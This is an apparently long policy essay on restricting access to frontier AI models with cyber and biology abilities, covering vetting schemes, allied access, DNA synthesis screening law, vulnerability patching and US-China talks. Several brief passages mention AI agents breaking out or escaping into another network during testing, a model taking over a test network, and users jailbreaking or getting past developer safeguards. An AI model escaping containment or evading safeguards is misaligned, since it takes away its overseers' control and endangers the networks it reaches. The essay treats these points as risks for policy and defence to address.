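A state-run scheme could start with the utility, because the government already knows that it exists and that people depend on it. The utility would name its contractor, the FBI would check the two people, and CISA would tell developers to give them access. If one of them had a 20-year-old conviction for hacking, an appeal panel could weigh it.

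The difficulty is the number of applicants. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. Even at two hours each, reviewing them would take about 50 people a full year, by which time the model would be several generations old. Hospitals and banks would add to the work.

CISA could avoid much of this vetting by running the model itself. It already scans, for free, the internet-facing systems of water utilities that ask. A team of a few hundred cleared staff could use a restricted model to test small utilities' networks and send each utility a list of repairs. The contractor would do the repairs without needing the model. The team would be a tempting target for spies because it would hold a list of weaknesses in the nation's water supply.

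### A virologist abroad

Suppose a virologist at a public university in Brazil is developing a vaccine against a mosquito-borne virus. Her work involves making altered versions of the virus, so a general-purpose model refuses many of her questions.

Until September 2026 she could not have used GPT-Rosalind. Her university can now apply, but OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories covers only American universities, so hers would need a business or enterprise agreement, an authorised person to apply, and a verified administrator to accept the terms. She would probably start in Discovery and need another review to reach Research. Alternatively, she could seek trusted access to OpenAI's ordinary models if her university has insider-threat controls like a drug company's, which many universities lack.

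A scheme run by the US government would probably serve her worse. The FBI knows little about most Brazilians, and the Select Agent Program does not register laboratories abroad. Officials who could not vet her might deny her access as a precaution. She does not vote in the United States, and few American politicians would complain on her behalf.

A government could vouch for its own researchers. Brazil's health authorities, for example, could confirm that a scientist's laboratory exists, that inspectors have visited it and that she works there. The United States could then accept their word, as countries accept each other's passports. This would work between governments that trust each other's checks. It would be risky where a government runs a secret weapons programme, because that government would vouch for its own weapons scientists. An AI developer cannot easily detect such deception,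 which is a strong reason to involve intelligence agencies in decisions about foreign biology laboratories.

### What allied governments got in 2026

Allied governments want access to restricted models so they can test them and use them to defend their own systems. At the start of July, the European Commission had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber but was still talking to Anthropic about getting Mythos through Glasswing, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that strategic partners should help set the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". A month later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process could tell whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

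By September Washington had a clearer policy. The request to hold new models back from AISI until American officials had tested them came from the national cyber director's office, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. AISI had been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

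The harm to allies depends mostly on how long they wait for access to the model. In cyber, they have about seven months to prepare before attackers can get a similar open-weight model. A 30-day wait would take up about a seventh of that time, and they would lose all of it if they never got the model. They would still receive patches for common software such as Windows, but American companies would not search the code of a French hospital network or a British tax system for vulnerabilities.

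The American argument is weaker for foreign testers than for other foreign users. AISI would examine a model in a secure environment with a small staff, and its findings have repeatedly helped American developers repair their safeguards. Keeping the model from AISI for a month removes skilled testers when developers can most easily act on their findings. In biology, an outbreak that starts with a jailbreak AISI could have found would also harm the United States, because it would spread across borders.

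### Favouritism, surveillance and small defenders

Companies and governments can both favour some firms unfairly. Glasswing's first partners included Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic, although any reasonable list would have included them because so much of the world runs on their software. A firm that Anthropic refuses can still try OpenAI, but if a government controlled access to every American model, one refusal would shut the firm out of all of them.

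The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how an administration could secretly give its own party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other party's committee. It presents no evidence that this has happened, but it calls for Congress to require disclosure and court review of any limits on a model. Publishing the criteria and the names of the partners would be an easy first step and would reveal little to attackers.

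Surveillance is a greater worry for researchers. A scientist's questions to a model can reveal an unpublished idea, and an official could misinterpret them. In 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over alleged failures to disclose ties to China. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later. Scientists who remember such cases may avoid a state-run scheme or ask the model only safe questions, and either would make the scheme less useful.

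The gun-check system shows how a government could partly limit the records it keeps on the people it checks. Federal law requires the FBI to delete identifying details about approved buyers within 24 hours, so that the checks do not create a register of gun owners. A government could similarly check a scientist's name and then delete it. The developer would keep the scientist's conversations with the model and hand them over only under a court order or when they pointed to a serious threat. The exception for serious threats would matter most in biology, but it would need a tight definition to stop officials from using it to read almost anything.

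Small defenders fare badly whether companies or governments decide, because companies overlook them and government offices make them wait. In cybersecurity, wrongly refusing a defender leaves a weakness unfixed, while refusing a criminal may only delay them a few months, until an open-weight model can do the same work. A quick check that admits most applicants is therefore probably best. Government would mainly supply the names of known criminals and a list of hospitals and utilities to admit first. In biology, wrongly refusing a virologist usually just delays their work, but wrongly admitting one could lead to an epidemic. Slower checks and a government veto are easier to justify there, as long as they apply to a narrow set of tasks and virologists can appeal.

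## How much can be controlled outside the AI companies

Once a developer has published an open-weight model, nobody can refuse access to it the way a company or government can refuse access to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones in general, and AISI's estimates for cyber range from four to seven months. GPT-6 Astra, which took over AISI's Zero Energy network, began rolling out on 3 September 2026. If the gap holds, attackers could have an open-weight model of similar ability between January and April 2027.

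The gap may be wider for long, complicated attacks, and an attacker still has to pay for the computers that run an open model. But any scheme aimed only at the leading developers mostly delays the risk, so its value depends on what others do in the meantime.

The American government has few ways to keep dangerous open-weight models from criminals. It could forbid American companies to publish the parameters of such models, but the ban would not cover Kimi K3 and several of its strongest rivals, which come from China. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill from October, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. This might protect agencies from faults hidden in the models, but criminals could still download them. Under Executive Order 14409, the attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people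 who use AI to break into computers, but this will mainly deter those whom American police can reach.

In biology, many of the relevant tools are not frontier models, so rules for frontier developers would not reach them. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Among 57 of the most advanced, 61.5% of those the survey classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, used roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, well below the thresholds in the European and American laws. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further.

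### What a few months are worth

In cyber, it could matter a great deal whether attackers get a similar open-weight model four months or seven months after a new model's release. Suppose defenders get the new model on the day it is released. They need two weeks to find a serious flaw and two more to confirm it, the software's maintainer takes the customary 90 days to repair it, and most users install the patch within another 60 days, for a total of 178 days. With a seven-month gap, this process would finish about a month before attackers had a similar model, but with a four-month gap, the patch would have been out for only a few days when they got one.

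A few months is too short to make a vaccine. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, and nobody can start on a vaccine against a pathogen that does not exist yet. Governments would do better to use the time to build defences that work against many pathogens and to control the physical steps an attacker still has to complete.

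### How synthesis screening works

The most promising of those steps to control is buying synthetic DNA. The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls it the highest-leverage chokepoint in the biological threat chain. Almost every way to engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and a few companies and countries supply the most complex genes.

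A supplier that screens an order compares it with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the order. Software can do most of this. If the order appears to match something dangerous, a specialist looks at it and may ask the customer for more information, refuse the order or alert the authorities. The supplier keeps a record in case investigators need it.

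Screening orders works the same way whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. It inconveniences few customers, because most orders contain nothing dangerous. Those few are mostly scientists who work on pathogens, and they can often show that they have a suitable laboratory.

Some researchers make DNA in their own laboratories with a benchtop synthesiser. The US health department's guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that the makers of these machines verify their customers too, and that the machines check each sequence before producing it.

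### The law in December 2026

American rules began as advice in April 2024, when the White House science office (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* to "encourage" suppliers to screen. The framework applied to buyers with federal research money and relied on suppliers to declare that they complied. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, but they missed that deadline by 15 months.

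During the delay, suppliers still faced a stricter standard under the old framework. It was due to start on 13 October 2026 and required them to judge sequences by what they do as well as by what they resemble. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted on 2 October that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised. Five weeks later, the government replaced the whole framework.

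*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes the US policy of 5 November. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use screening software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

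The policy also has penalties. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The government can also sue under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

But the policy applies only to people who take federal money, so a private company or individual who takes none can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. A later president could also change the policy without Congress, and NIST's duties depend on funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

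| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US framework of 2024 | Replaced on 5 November 2026 | Buyers with federal research money |
| US national policy of November 2026 | Takes full effect in October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-sciences money, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| S. 3741, a Senate bill | Introduced in January 2026; lapses in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it | Gene synthesis suppliers, whoever their customers are |
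| UK guidance of 2024 | Published | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers in the EU market, if adopted |

S. 3741, a bill from the Republican senator Tom Cotton, would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). It would also set up a testing ground at NIST for new biosecurity tools. The House has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two early in 2027 and give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Even on that timetable, the rules would not arrive until 2028, and open-weight developers will probably have matched the best models of 2026 long before then.

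### Why a careful supplier loses business

Gene synthesis companies started screening orders before any government required it. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA to a London address. In 2009 five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and wrote a shared screening protocol, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that the consortium's members now hold most of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

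That is a better record than self-governance has produced in many industries, but the share of capacity covered can be much higher than the share of companies that screen. If two large companies made 80% of the world's synthetic genes and eight small ones made the rest, screening by the large pair would cover 80% of capacity but only 20% of companies. IFP estimates that roughly 80% of companies must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, has two goals for 2030. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

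Competition makes it hard to reach those figures voluntarily. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening is roughly fixed. Most of the screening cost comes from orders that resemble something dangerous, because a highly paid employee has to work out what the order is and whether the customer may have it.

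Suppose one order in 100 needs two hours of review by a specialist who costs $100 an hour. That adds $2 to the average order, which is 0.4% of the price of a $500 gene but 5% of a $40 order, and 5% could be the supplier's entire profit. A competitor that skips the check can charge less and deliver the same DNA sooner. Screening benefits the public, who are not paying for the order.

Free screening software reduces this cost, but companies still need the specialist's time. A rule that applies to every supplier removes the competitive disadvantage, which is why several companies have asked for one. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that he wants "a level playing field that makes responsible behavior mandatory". GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed in June by life scientists, technologists, security experts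 and former White House officials, also calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

Companies that already screen would gain from a law that raised their competitors' costs, so legislators should be wary of letting them write it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry capture of the regulator among the main risks. A law that required suppliers to pass a NIST test using software of their choice, including free software, would be much harder to turn against small suppliers than one that required a particular product.

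Public pressure, which helps enforce many voluntary schemes, is also hard to use here. Monrad and colleagues want companies and governments to limit what they disclose so that a malicious buyer cannot tell which suppliers are lax. A campaigner who published a scorecard of DNA suppliers, like the ones that rate AI companies, could help malicious buyers find the lax ones. A confidential inspection backed by a fine avoids this problem, and only a government can impose one on a company that has not agreed to it.

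The November policy is a useful compromise. Many suppliers sell to both universities and private companies, and it may be simpler for them to screen everyone than to run two systems. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes they will screen everyone, according to 王. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to do the same.

### From a discovered flaw to an installed patch

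Cyber has no equivalent of the DNA supplier, so the main defence outside the AI companies is to repair flaws before attackers use them.

Someone who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers try to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, write a patch and test that the patch doesn't break anything else. They then release the patch, usually with a public notice and a reference number for the flaw. Each organisation that uses the software then has to find its own copies and install the patch.

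AI has greatly sped up only the finding of software flaws, and Project Glasswing's reports came faster than many open-source maintainers could handle them. Poor reports also waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after receiving many worthless reports written with AI.

Installation is often slower still. A hospital may have to test a patch on old equipment and then take the equipment out of service. Some devices no longer receive patches. In March 2017, the maintainers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, released a patch for a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax told its staff to install it within 48 hours, but nobody patched an old website for customer disputes. Attackers got in through that site in May and took data on about 147 million people.

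A patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. AI speeds up this comparison, so an organisation that installs patches slowly may become less safe when maintainers release them quickly.

Governments can get fixes installed faster. Since 2021, CISA has published a list of flaws that attackers have used. Its original directive gave civilian federal agencies two weeks, by default, to repair newly discovered ones. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, found in 2024 that organisations of all kinds took a median of 174 days to repair flaws on the list and 621 days to repair others. Part of the difference is probably because the listed flaws are more alarming anyway. But even the median for listed flaws is longer than the four-month gap.

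### The clearinghouse and CISA

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register, addresses several of these delays. It gave the Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and willing companies, 30 days to form the clearinghouse now called Gold Eagle.

The order gives the clearinghouse three tasks. The first is to coordinate the search for flaws, so that five companies do not scan the same program and send its maintainers five reports of the same flaw. The second is to confirm that reported flaws are real, which would save maintainers much of the work they complain about. The third is to decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute the patches.

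This is a sensible job for a government, since no company can see what all the others have found. But the order does not forbid the NSA from spying with flaws it learns of through the clearinghouse. The agency has spied with flaws it found itself, so a company might reasonably report directly to the maintainers instead. A public rule that every flaw must go to the maintainers within a few days would make companies more willing to take part. The clearinghouse could also publish how many flaws it has confirmed and how many users have patched them, which would measure its success much better than the number of flaws found.

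The order also gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that speed up the defence of federal systems and expand AI-enabled defensive services. CISA's directives bind only civilian federal agencies, so CISA can advise a water utility or a private hospital but can't order either to install a patch.

CISA also lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. On 12 November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency, an increase of about 3%, MeriTalk reports. Their plan includes more than $60 million to fill critical posts and would keep at least ten regional offices and a cybersecurity adviser for each state and territory.

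The same proposal sets aside at least $5 million for AI-enabled tests of civilian agencies' defences. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy is $168, so this would pay for almost 30,000 simulated attacks. Computing is therefore unlikely to limit the work. CISA is more likely to run short of people to supervise the tests and help agencies fix the problems they find, so funding for staff may matter more than funding for AI. One adviser per state is also too few to give much help to 50,000 community water systems.

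### What only states can negotiate

Companies in different countries can share research, but they cannot promise that their governments will restrain a spy agency, open a laboratory to inspectors or stop a domestic competitor from publishing a model. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue between the two governments. The next exchange was due by November.

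An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents that an American company was testing escaped into a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might think the NSA was attacking. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and help them stop the agents. But this works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

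Agreements on cyber conduct have a mixed record. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye recorded fewer break-ins by Chinese groups around that time, although the decline had begun a year earlier. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Both countries want to keep spying on each other, which makes a broad promise hard to keep and to check.

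Their interests are closer in biology, because an epidemic that began in either country would soon reach the other. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing it. An agreement on synthesis screening would be easier to verify, since officials could test suppliers in both countries. It would also need few participants, because few countries supply complex genes.

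Governments could make progress even without a treaty. Hopkins argues that US conditions for selling to its market may lead foreign suppliers to screen, just as exporters often adopt the rules of their largest customer. The November policy gives foreign suppliers that sell to American universities a reason to screen, and a law covering the whole American market would give foreign suppliers a stronger one.

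Open-weight models are harder to negotiate over. China gains influence when developers worldwide build on its models, and it has little reason to give that up while American companies lead with closed ones. The two governments might be able to make a narrower promise, that each will have its own experts test a model for dangerous biological abilities before the developer publishes the weights. Neither would have to show the other its tests. The United States would find it awkward to ask for this while its own reviews remain voluntary and cover only cyber risks.

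### Whether these measures can replace oversight of developers

Someone who thinks governments should leave AI developers alone could make a strong case from these measures. Screening and patching work against every model, including those no regulator can reach, and they don't require officials to judge what a model might do. Money spent defending a hospital's network makes it safer from all attackers, while the same money spent reviewing GPT-6 Astra gains a few months.

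The case for controls outside the AI companies is fairly persuasive in cyber, but these defences still depend on the developers. SecureBio calls the early access that defenders got to Mythos an "ad hoc success" that relied on one company's responsible choice. If a competitor released an equally capable model to everyone on the first day, CISA and software maintainers would lose their head start. The most useful rule for developers may therefore be a modest requirement to warn the government and give selected defenders access before a general release.

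Patching also doesn't stop a company's own agents from breaking out during a test. Only the developer can watch an unreleased model closely enough to prevent that.

In biology, even very good screening would not make developers' safeguards redundant, because each successful attempt to misuse AI could be a catastrophe. For example, suppose there were 100 serious attempts to misuse AI to make a pathogen. If developers' safeguards stopped 80% of them and screening stopped 90% of the rest, two would get through. Screening alone would let ten through, and developers' safeguards alone would let 20 through. The real percentages are unknown, and the two layers are probably not independent, because the most skilled people will be more likely to get past both.

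As open-weight models improve, more of those 100 people will be able to avoid developers' safeguards, and the number who get through will rise from two towards ten. Screening will therefore matter more each year, which is a good reason to pass a screening law soon, since writing the rules and certifying the suppliers takes years. The argument for relaxing safeguards on closed models now is weaker, because for several months after each release only closed models have the newest abilities.

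王 reports that Gronvall describes screening as only one of many tools and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals. Those measures would also help against natural epidemics, so they would be worth having even if no one ever misused an AI model.

The two kinds of oversight would also work better if their reports went to the same place. Under the November policy, verified screening software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. An AI developer might separately notice that one of its users keeps asking about the same pathogen. Either fact alone could have an innocent explanation, but together they would justify an FBI visit. The FBI might never connect them, because no American law clearly requires the developer to report the user before someone is hurt.
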